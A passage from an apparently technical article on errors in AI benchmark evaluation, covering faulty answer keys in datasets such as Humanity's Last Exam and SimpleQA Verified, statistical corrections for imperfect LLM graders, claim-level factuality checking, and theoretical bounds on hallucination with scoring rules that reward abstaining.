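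*Verifying the Verifiers* has the same limitation. Each of its 1,749 items, drawn from 14 datasets, pairs a document with a statement that the document may or may not support. Four models judged every item, and at least one of them contradicted the original label on about 40% of the items. Three automatic judges then assessed the models' reasoning and discarded any that seemed incomplete, illogical or unfaithful to the evidence. Two human annotators reviewed each of the remaining 344 items.

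The annotators found 117 mislabelled items and 159 ambiguous ones, and attributed the other 68 disagreements to the models. So at least 276 of the 1,749 items (16%) were faulty. One ambiguous item requires the reader to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, which the document doesn't explain. The cleaned dataset is called ClearFacts, and the ambiguous items form a separate set, GrayFacts.

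To estimate how many faults a method like this has missed, an auditor can check a random sample of the unflagged items. If F is the number of faulty items found among the flagged ones, U is the number of unflagged items, and the auditor finds u faulty items in a sample of s unflagged ones, then

estimated number of faulty items = F + U × u/s

Here F is 276 and U is 1,405. Suppose an auditor checked 150 of the 1,405 unflagged items and found three faults. That rate would imply about 28 faults among all the unflagged items, bringing the total to 304, or 17.4% of the dataset. Three faults in 150 are compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.4% to 5.7%, so the total could be between 16% and 20%. Unflagged items can add more to the total than this, as they did in Land and Bikel's data.

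Cleaning changed the ranking of the models that *Verifying the Verifiers* compared. MiniCheck, a small model built for this kind of checking, fell from second to fifth among nine models. The scores below are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements.

| Model | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
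| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck had ranked high partly because it matched the original labels on ambiguous items, where a well-reasoned answer could count as wrong. But the cleaning method may exaggerate its fall. An item could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of the four flagging models had contradicted its label, so models that answer like those four were bound to score badly there. When MiniCheck's answer differed from a label that all four matched, no human checked the label, and it stayed in ClearFacts even if it was wrong. The study excluded the four flagging models from the ranking to reduce bias, but the other large models may give many of the same answers.

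### Three views of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, about 41% of them in mathematics. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that a question with an exact answer qualified only if every model they tried got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could qualify even if one model got it right. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of the resulting questions stumped the models.

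This is a much stricter filter than SimpleQA's, so it could have concentrated wrong keys much more. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed the filter. Then 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to human reviewers, or 27%, would have had wrong keys. This is a rough illustration, because some attempts may have been revisions of the same question. The reviewers would have caught some of the wrong keys, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to verify every solution in full.

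In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its agent and independent experts compared the answers with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and that the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the share contradicted as 29%.

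Phan and colleagues later reported a disagreement rate of about 18% for a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. They estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole benchmark, based on audits in which students at leading US universities worked through samples of 200 questions. If 15.4% is the share in one such sample, its 95% interval is about 11% to 21%.

The third audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. The auditors accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 27% accepted unchanged understates the share of sound questions, because many revisions corrected only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores. "Uncertain" often meant that the auditors lacked the expertise or evidence to decide, especially in engineering and the humanities.

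Their model scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other six models they list. Some changes corrected formatting or notation, so the share of wrong answers is probably lower.

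| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagrees | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree after several reviews and a reply from the author | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | Experts disagree after discussion with organisers and authors | 15.4% |
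| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, text only | Auditors changed the question or answer | about 26% |

The rule for settling disagreements explains most of the gap between 18% and 29%. When Phan and colleagues counted a question as disputed if a single expert objected, their rate rose to 25%. They defend their original, stricter rule by pointing out that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. But question writers, who had prizes and co-authorship at stake, could also argue against the reviewers' objections, which may have lowered the rate.

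The audits also accepted different evidence. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a search of published papers may not confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and Phan and colleagues say that some outside reviewers instead looked for sources that supported the answer without comparing it with the other options. FutureHouse's rate may therefore count some defensible answers as errors. But if outsiders can't verify an answer, people checking whether a model was graded correctly can't verify it either.

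After the repairs, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the changed questions and 43% on the full set. This gap is expected from adversarial selection, because a fairly easy question could get past the filter if its key was wrong, and correcting the key makes it easy again. Another possible explanation is that some corrections lean towards what models tend to say, because Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to help find and propose repairs.

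The repairs hardly affected the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and stayed first, and the other six models kept their order, except that one tie was broken. A key with many faults can evidently produce much the same ranking as a repaired one while understating accuracy by eight or more points. The audit may therefore be unnecessary for finding the best model, but it is needed for estimating the error floor.

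### How close models are to SimpleQA Verified's error floor

In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was therefore 27.9%. If 3% of the questions were faulty, as in the original SimpleQA, and the model missed them all, they would account for about 11% of its errors, and its error rate would be roughly 25 percentage points above the floor.

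The 3% is probably too high for SimpleQA Verified, because Haas and colleagues removed or corrected the faults they found. They don't give an error rate for the finished key. The near-perfect scores of models with search suggest that few faults remain, though a model that searches may find the same mistaken page as the key's writers did. The table shows how the share of errors caused by the key would grow under two assumptions:

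| Model's accuracy | If 3% of items are faulty | If 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 11% of errors | 4% of errors |
| 90% | 30% | 10% |
| 95% | 60% | 20% |
| 97% | 100% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro's result is a year old, and the strongest models of late 2026 are probably closer to the floor. Their scores need careful interpretation because evaluators have changed how they run the test. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to guess when unsure and retired its earlier scores (Epoch AI, *SimpleQA Verified*, 2026). An increase between an old score and a new one could therefore come partly from this instruction. Epoch AI also reports plain accuracy, while Haas and colleagues rank models by F1.

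Leaked questions can also take a model past the floor. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct saw this dataset in training.

Once a model reaches 95%, it misses only 50 of the 1,000 questions, and at four minutes each, two people could check all of them in a day. They would learn directly how many of the misses came from errors in the answer key, which is safer than applying a fault rate from an older version of the test.

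## Measuring the errors of automatic graders

Even with a perfect answer key, a grader that accepts only 82% of fully correct responses adds 18 points to the error floor. Accepting incorrect responses has the opposite effect and inflates the scores of weak models. An evaluator who knows how often each mistake happens can estimate the score a perfect grader would give.

### From the grader's score to the true rate

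If "correct" is the positive class, the responses that a grader accepts are either correct (true positives) or wrong (false positives).

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

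Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where an imperfect test distorts the estimated share of people who are ill. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often. Because the formula divides by J, a poor grader magnifies every error in the other numbers.

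J can be low when the grader has no answer key. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß et al., 2025) paired 1,001 answers from a Reddit science forum with subtly falsified versions. GPT-4o judged single answers with 67% accuracy and identified the false answer in a pair 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on both tasks. On an even mix of true and false answers, 67% accuracy means J is only 0.34, so the correction would roughly triple any error in the observed rate. Newer models surely do better.

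### The graders of the FACTS Leaderboard

Google's FACTS Leaderboard has four tests. Parametric covers questions models answer from memory, Search covers questions they may look up, Grounding covers long responses based on a supplied document, and Multimodal covers questions about images. The overall FACTS Score is the average accuracy across the four. Kaggle, a machine learning competition platform, runs the leaderboard for Google DeepMind and holds the private questions.

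Gemini 3 Pro led at the launch in December 2025 with a FACTS Score of 68.8, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.1 and GPT-5 at 61.8. By late March 2026, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 led Grounding with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Search with 85.6% and Parametric with 78.9%. Newer models may well have overtaken both.

The Multimodal grader gives separate verdicts on whether a response covers the essential facts that human annotators listed for the image and whether it contradicts those facts, common knowledge or the image. For example, a response about a mural failed because it described the artist's signature as white and on the painting, when the annotators had recorded black text below the painting.

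Cheng and colleagues compared the grader's contradiction verdicts with human annotations. With "no contradiction" as the positive class, sensitivity was 82.3% and specificity 78.3%, so J is 0.606. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corrected rate of "no contradiction" is (0.588 + 0.783 − 1)/0.606 = 0.61.

| Model | Responses the grader found free of contradictions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 71% |
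| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 61% |
| Grok 4 | 32.0% | 17% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 22.0% | 0.5% |

Scores above 55% rise and scores below it fall. The order stays the same, but the gap between any two scores grows by a factor of 1/0.606, or 1.65. The last row is hard to believe, because it would mean nearly every response from Grok 4 Fast contained a contradiction.

The coverage verdict had a sensitivity of 64.2% and a specificity of 82.6% in the validation. On the leaderboard, the grader found that 68.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses covered the essential facts. Correcting this figure for the grader's error rates gives 109%, which is impossible. Sampling error in the validation may explain part of this, but the grader also seems to have recognised complete responses more reliably on the leaderboard than in the validation.

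One possible reason for such mismatches is that the validation and the leaderboard may use different units. For contradictions, the annotators checked each response sentence by sentence, whereas the leaderboard scores whole responses. The published precision and recall imply that 72% of the validated items had no contradiction, while the highest share the grader found for any of the 15 models was 65.1%. The validated items would be expected to have a higher share if they were sentences, because a response is free of contradictions only if all its sentences are. The share could also be higher if the validation used responses from better models.

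Whether a grader judges single sentences or whole responses matters because errors add up. If a grader checked each sentence separately and accepted 82.3% of the sound ones, a response of five sound sentences would pass only 38% of the time (0.823⁵), assuming independent mistakes. The Multimodal grader gives one verdict for the whole response, so its real sensitivity could be higher or lower than 82.3%. The corrected figures in the table are better read as a demonstration of the method than as estimates of the models' performance.

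The Grounding graders have a cleaner validation, because Cheng and colleagues compared their verdicts on 320 whole responses with human ratings. The published figures imply these counts:

| Grader | Grounded responses accepted | Ungrounded responses rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (83%) | 33 of 68 (49%) | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (73%) | 46 of 68 (68%) | 0.40 |

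The leaderboard averages the two graders, so a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, give or take five points because of the validation sample's size. GPT-5.2's score of 76.2% is close to that. Nearly all of its responses may be grounded, or the graders may accept its responses more readily than those in the validation set. Cheng and colleagues used two graders because models tend to favour their own outputs, and one of the two is another OpenAI model.

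At the other end, a model whose responses were all ungrounded should score about 42%, but o3 scored 36.2%. A separate rule that fails responses for not addressing the request could explain some of the shortfall. Otherwise, the graders must be stricter with o3 than they were in the validation.

For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues kept Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only grader after checking that a mixed panel of three models ranked the systems in the same way. This agreement gives some reassurance about favouritism, but it doesn't measure the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

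### When models share one correction

Applying one correction to every model assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for all of them. This assumption can easily fail. For example, longer responses give a grader more to misread, and some models phrase their answers in ways that make graders more likely to accept them.

Suppose two models both give responses free of contradictions 70% of the time. The grader's specificity is 78.3% for both, but its sensitivity is 82.3% for the first model and 75% for the second, which writes longer responses. The observed rates are then 64.1% and 59.0%. If the evaluator corrects both with the first model's figures, the estimates are 70% and 62%. The true gap is zero, but the correction widens the measured gap from 5 points to 8. The observed gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 5.9 points, so a difference of this size in sensitivity could account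 for most of it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which the true scores are known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, these were the estimates:

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
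| Raw grader scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One shared correction | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The comparison already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made it far worse. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Correcting each model separately removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use.

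Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model, and the difference in J between models with an interval, before applying a shared correction. This check would have given a clear warning on biology but not on mathematics. There, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6) when the two models were practically tied. An interval that includes zero may only mean that the validation sample was too small to detect a difference.

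### How the validation sample widens the interval

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, and that uncertainty carries over to the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁]/J²

Here p is the observed rate over n responses, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct responses in the validation sample. The 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors either side. (For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which keeps the interval from being too narrow.)

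The example below uses Gemini 2.5 Pro's corrected figure of 61%, based on the 1,522 Multimodal questions. Its validation samples are invented, and 72% of the responses in each contain no contradictions.

| Knowledge of the grader's error rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Exact | 61% ± 4.1 points |
| From 1,000 validated responses | 61% ± 5.8 points |
| From 200 validated responses | 61% ± 10.2 points |

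The uncorrected score would have an interval of only ±2.5 points, but the interval would be centered on the wrong value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 200 validation labels, intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Lee and colleagues mention that about 200 labels can be enough for an interval less than ten points wide. In their example, the specificity is 70% and the observed rate is 30%, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. With the same grader and an observed rate of 50%, 200 labels split evenly between correct and wrong responses give an interval about 21 points wide.

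The best way to split human labels between correct and incorrect responses depends on how often the model is right. For a model that is nearly always right, θ is close to 1 and the specificity term almost disappears, so most of the labels should go to correct responses. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten responses of each kind, then using the results to decide how to split the rest.

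The evaluator could also ignore the grader and average the human labels. With 200 labels on Gemini 2.5 Pro's own responses, the interval would be ±6.8 points, compared with ±10.2 if the same number of labels were used to correct the grader. Lee and colleagues work out when each approach is more precise, assuming unlimited automatic grades. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, correcting it is never the more precise approach when they are below about 85%. Even at 95%, correction is more precise only for models with a true accuracy between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven graders they tested on human preferences between chatbot responses did well enough for correction to be more precise, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

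When its assumption holds, the correction takes less human labeling, because one validation sample can serve 15 models, while averaging human labels takes a new sample for each model.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

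estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate in the labelled sample)

Suppose people label a random 200 of a model's 1,522 responses and find 62% free of contradictions. The grader accepts 57% of those 200 but 58.8% of all 1,522, which suggests the labelled sample was slightly worse than the rest. With λ = 0.59, the estimate for all 1,522 is 62 + 0.59 × 1.8 = 63.1%.

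The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the value that makes the interval narrowest. For a large set of responses, Fiedler gives this value as roughly θ(1 − θ)J/[p(1 − p)], which is 0.59 for the Multimodal grader and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The interval is then about ±5.6 points, compared with ±6.8 from the human labels alone. If the grader is useless, J and λ are both zero and the method returns the rate from the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by zero.

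On Fiedler's biology questions, with Mistral Large as the grader, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, when the true lead was 4.8. The true lead fell just below the PPI++ interval of 5.9 to 23.7. On mathematics, the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference with both graders tested.

This method requires the labelled responses to resemble the ones under evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can be biased if they don't. For example, suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If we reuse labels from a model that is right 75% of the time to evaluate one that is right 50% of the time, the estimate with λ = 1 is 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 50%, because the grader's error rates are the same for both models. Fiedler shows that prediction-powered inference is valid with another model's labels only when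 λ = 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

A team that can label a random sample of each model's responses should normally use PPI++. If it has only one old validation set, it has to assume that the grader's error rates are the same on new models as on that set, and it should at least check this on a few responses from each new model.

A weak grader can save few human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons between chatbot responses. If both responses are equally likely to win and the grader's mistakes are symmetrical, this level of agreement saves at most 13% of the human labels. The paper trains a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 and people will agree, so that an analysis can use automatic labels selectively. Factuality graders should save more, because it is easier to predict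 whether an answer matches a key than which response people prefer. For a model that is right 97% of the time and a grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity, the saving is about a third.

### Long answers split into claims

A biography can contain dozens of facts, so a single verdict for the whole response loses a lot of information. Many evaluations instead have a language model split the response into claims and check each one against search results. The score is usually the share of claims that the evidence supports.

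Amatya, Setty and colleagues audited one such grader, VeriScore, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They had used it to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five versions trained to be more factual. They drew 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models and at most one from any response. Two thirds came from biographies and the rest from answers to general factual requests. They balanced the sample across VeriScore's verdicts and across automatic labels for whether a claim was relevant to the request.

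Two of the researchers then labelled the claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. They saw each claim with its surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, and judged it from that evidence alone. They could answer "cannot tell", which counted as unsupported. On claims where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

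These percentages, unlike sensitivity and specificity, give the chance that a given verdict is right, so an evaluator can apply them directly to the grader's verdicts. Suppose VeriScore checks 1,000 claims and marks 100 as unsupported.

| VeriScore's verdict | Claims | In fact supported | In fact unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 900 | 873 | 27 |
| Unsupported | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Total | 1,000 | 908 | 92 |

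The corrected unsupported rate is 9.2%, close to the reported 10%, because the 35 wrong rejections and 27 wrong acceptances largely cancel. But 62 verdicts are still wrong. More than a third of the flagged claims are supported, and the grader misses 29% of the unsupported ones. Someone who only needs the overall rate could accept these errors, but deleting every flagged claim from an article would remove 35 supported claims and leave 27 unsupported ones.

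Whether the errors nearly cancel depends on the rate. VeriScore marked 56.5% of claims in the untrained model's biographies as unsupported. The same percentages would correct this to 38% and would imply that 21% of the verdicts were wrong.

The 97% and 65% also probably wouldn't hold for a model with only 10% unsupported claims, because the chance that a verdict is right depends on the share of claims that are supported. At the rates in those biographies, the audit figures imply that VeriScore accepts only about 68% of supported claims. A grader with that sensitivity could not accept 90% of a model's claims, even if all of them were supported. A team evaluating a stronger model therefore needs its own audit. The published figures also cover only the 203 claims on which the two annotators agreed. They disagreed on another 58, which were probably harder to judge, so VeriScore's error rate over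 all claims may be higher.

Suppose a response passes only when every claim in it passes. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of supported claims would then fail about 24% of flawless 27-claim responses, again assuming its mistakes are independent.

Even a perfect reading of the evidence wouldn't settle whether a claim is true. The annotators judged only what the search had found, so they, like VeriScore, counted a true claim as unsupported if the results didn't support it. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for the models that wrote long responses, and the models' ranking changed.

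Splitting a response into claims also introduces errors. Two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. The lists sometimes included bare song titles, or nearly the same sentence twice. Scores also depend on how responses with no claims are treated. One version of the model usually answered in a word or so, and its average on the general requests was 10% when responses with no claims counted as zero and 78% when Amatya and colleagues left them out.

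## Facts a model could not have learned and how to score "I don't know"

Even with a perfect answer key and grader, a model can give a wrong answer because it never had the fact it needed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, derive a lower bound on how often this happens and propose a way to score "I don't know" answers. The paper is about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements from a language model. It was first released in September 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

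### From recognising true statements to producing them

The theory covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues assume that all this text is true and show that the model will still produce falsehoods.

Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Imagine a pile of statements. Half are true and come from the same source as the training text, and half are drawn at random from E plausible false statements. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If there are V valid statements, then

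rate of false output ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the source text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the pile. Each false statement has a weight of 1/(2E) in the pile, but the model produces any false statement the classifier accepts with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice that weight. True statements that the classifier rejects also have half the weight in the pile that they have in the source. A calibrated model puts as much probability below the threshold as the source does. True statements below the threshold can have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest goes to false ones.

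For questions, V and E are the numbers of valid and false answers to each one. Suppose 80% of questions are about people whose birthdays the model has memorised and 20% are about people it has never encountered. For the unfamiliar people, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It misjudges 20% of the true half of the pile and none of the false half, a classification error of 10%. Since δ is zero here, doubling this error and subtracting V/E, which is 1/364, gives a bound of 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

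The bound is uninformative for a badly calibrated model. The lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) give the example of a model that always answers "I don't know", which never says anything false but has a δ close to 1. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its prediction loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

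### Estimating unseen facts from facts seen once

Nobody can directly count the facts that are missing from a training text. Alan Turing's "missing mass" estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gets around this by counting the ones that appear exactly once. Suppose a small training text mentions birthdays 20 times:

| Person | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 8 |
| Marie Curie | 5 |
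| Charles Darwin | 3 |
| Four other people | 1 each |

Four of the 20 mentions are singletons, meaning that the person appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. If we hide each mention in turn, the person is missing from the other 19 in only those four cases. The next mention from the same source therefore has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new.

The singleton rate is a share of mentions, so it is 20% even though four of the seven people (57%) appear only once. The model may have memorised all four. They matter because they indicate how often it will encounter people who were not in its training data.

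Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, whose answers follow no pattern. With N training examples and at least E wrong answers to every question, they prove that, with 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure is approximate, and the exact bound depends on the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 18% with 100 million examples, 7.7% with one million, and below zero with 10,000.

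The bound is nearly the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it declines as often as the source would and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple language models trained on film facts. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

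### What this floor covers

The bound applies to a calibrated pretrained model that answers as often as its training text does, and it assumes that the questions follow the same distribution as that text. A benchmark of obscure facts will contain many more unseen facts than that distribution would, so an evaluator can't use the singleton rate as the benchmark's error floor.

A model that abstains, searches or receives further training could, in principle, never give a wrong answer, so its floor for wrong answers is zero. But if the test counts "I don't know" as an error, unseen facts still add to the floor. Without tools, even the best model can name an unseen birthday only about once in 365 attempts. A question about that birthday can therefore add nothing to the floor when only wrong answers count as errors, but almost one full error when abstentions count too.

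A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few errors either. Books and articles tend to be cited repeatedly, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

### Objections to the assumptions and to "inevitable"

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real training text contains errors, states facts in several ways and doesn't match the questions users ask. They expect each departure from their assumptions to raise the error rate. That seems right for errors in the text but less so for users' questions, because users who ask mostly about famous people would see fewer errors.

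Another objection is that a model might avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine this using Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 version of the theory. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. Hallucination requires innovation, and they prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability. So giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops producing new statements.

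This result assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but fails when facts follow from one another. A model trained on text that gives Marie Curie's birth year as 1867 can infer that she was born before 1900, even if that statement never appears in its training data.

Partial miscalibration can still reduce hallucination. When Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training T5-Small, a small language model, its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, though it would have improved slightly without the repetition. The same repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, so the method may not work on current models.

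A much stronger claim is that every language model must hallucinate. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue for it by listing all possible models and all possible questions. They define the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. (They also claim that every model fails infinitely often, but their proof matches question k with model k mod (k + 1), which is always model k, so it gives only one failure per model.)

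Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that a model can fail on infinitely many inputs but argue that these failures may hardly ever occur. For example, a model might fail only on questions longer than a million words, which almost nobody asks. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as small as desired, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. I see no conflict with the singleton bound, because "enough" data would have to include the arbitrary facts in question.

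Mohsin and colleagues also use the fact that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Their theorem assumes the model can answer only yes or no, so it doesn't apply to a model that can say it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) likewise argues that hallucination in general isn't inevitable because models can abstain, though accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable.

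### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If only correct answers earn credit, a guess may gain a point and "I don't know" never can. Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to guess when unsure:

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
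| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction to guess, o4-mini has the higher accuracy despite giving nearly four times as many wrong answers. Telling both models to guess eliminates its lead. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

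A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4:

| Confidence | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
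|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 | Decline |
| 75% | 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 | Answer |

Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, and Kalai and colleagues think it is easier to understand.

Penalties for wrong answers also increase the effect of errors in the answer key. If 2.8% of the key's answers are wrong, as in the original SimpleQA check, a model that knew everything and always answered would score 97.2 out of 100 with no penalty. It would score 88.8 with a penalty of L = 3 and 72 with L = 9.

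### The experiment with stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the prompt states how answers will be scored. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 this way on the full SimpleQA set. The prompts offered 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 points for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers.

They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answered twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined. When told in the prompt that abstaining earned nothing, the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

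Each cell below gives the average score without and then with this check:

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
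| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

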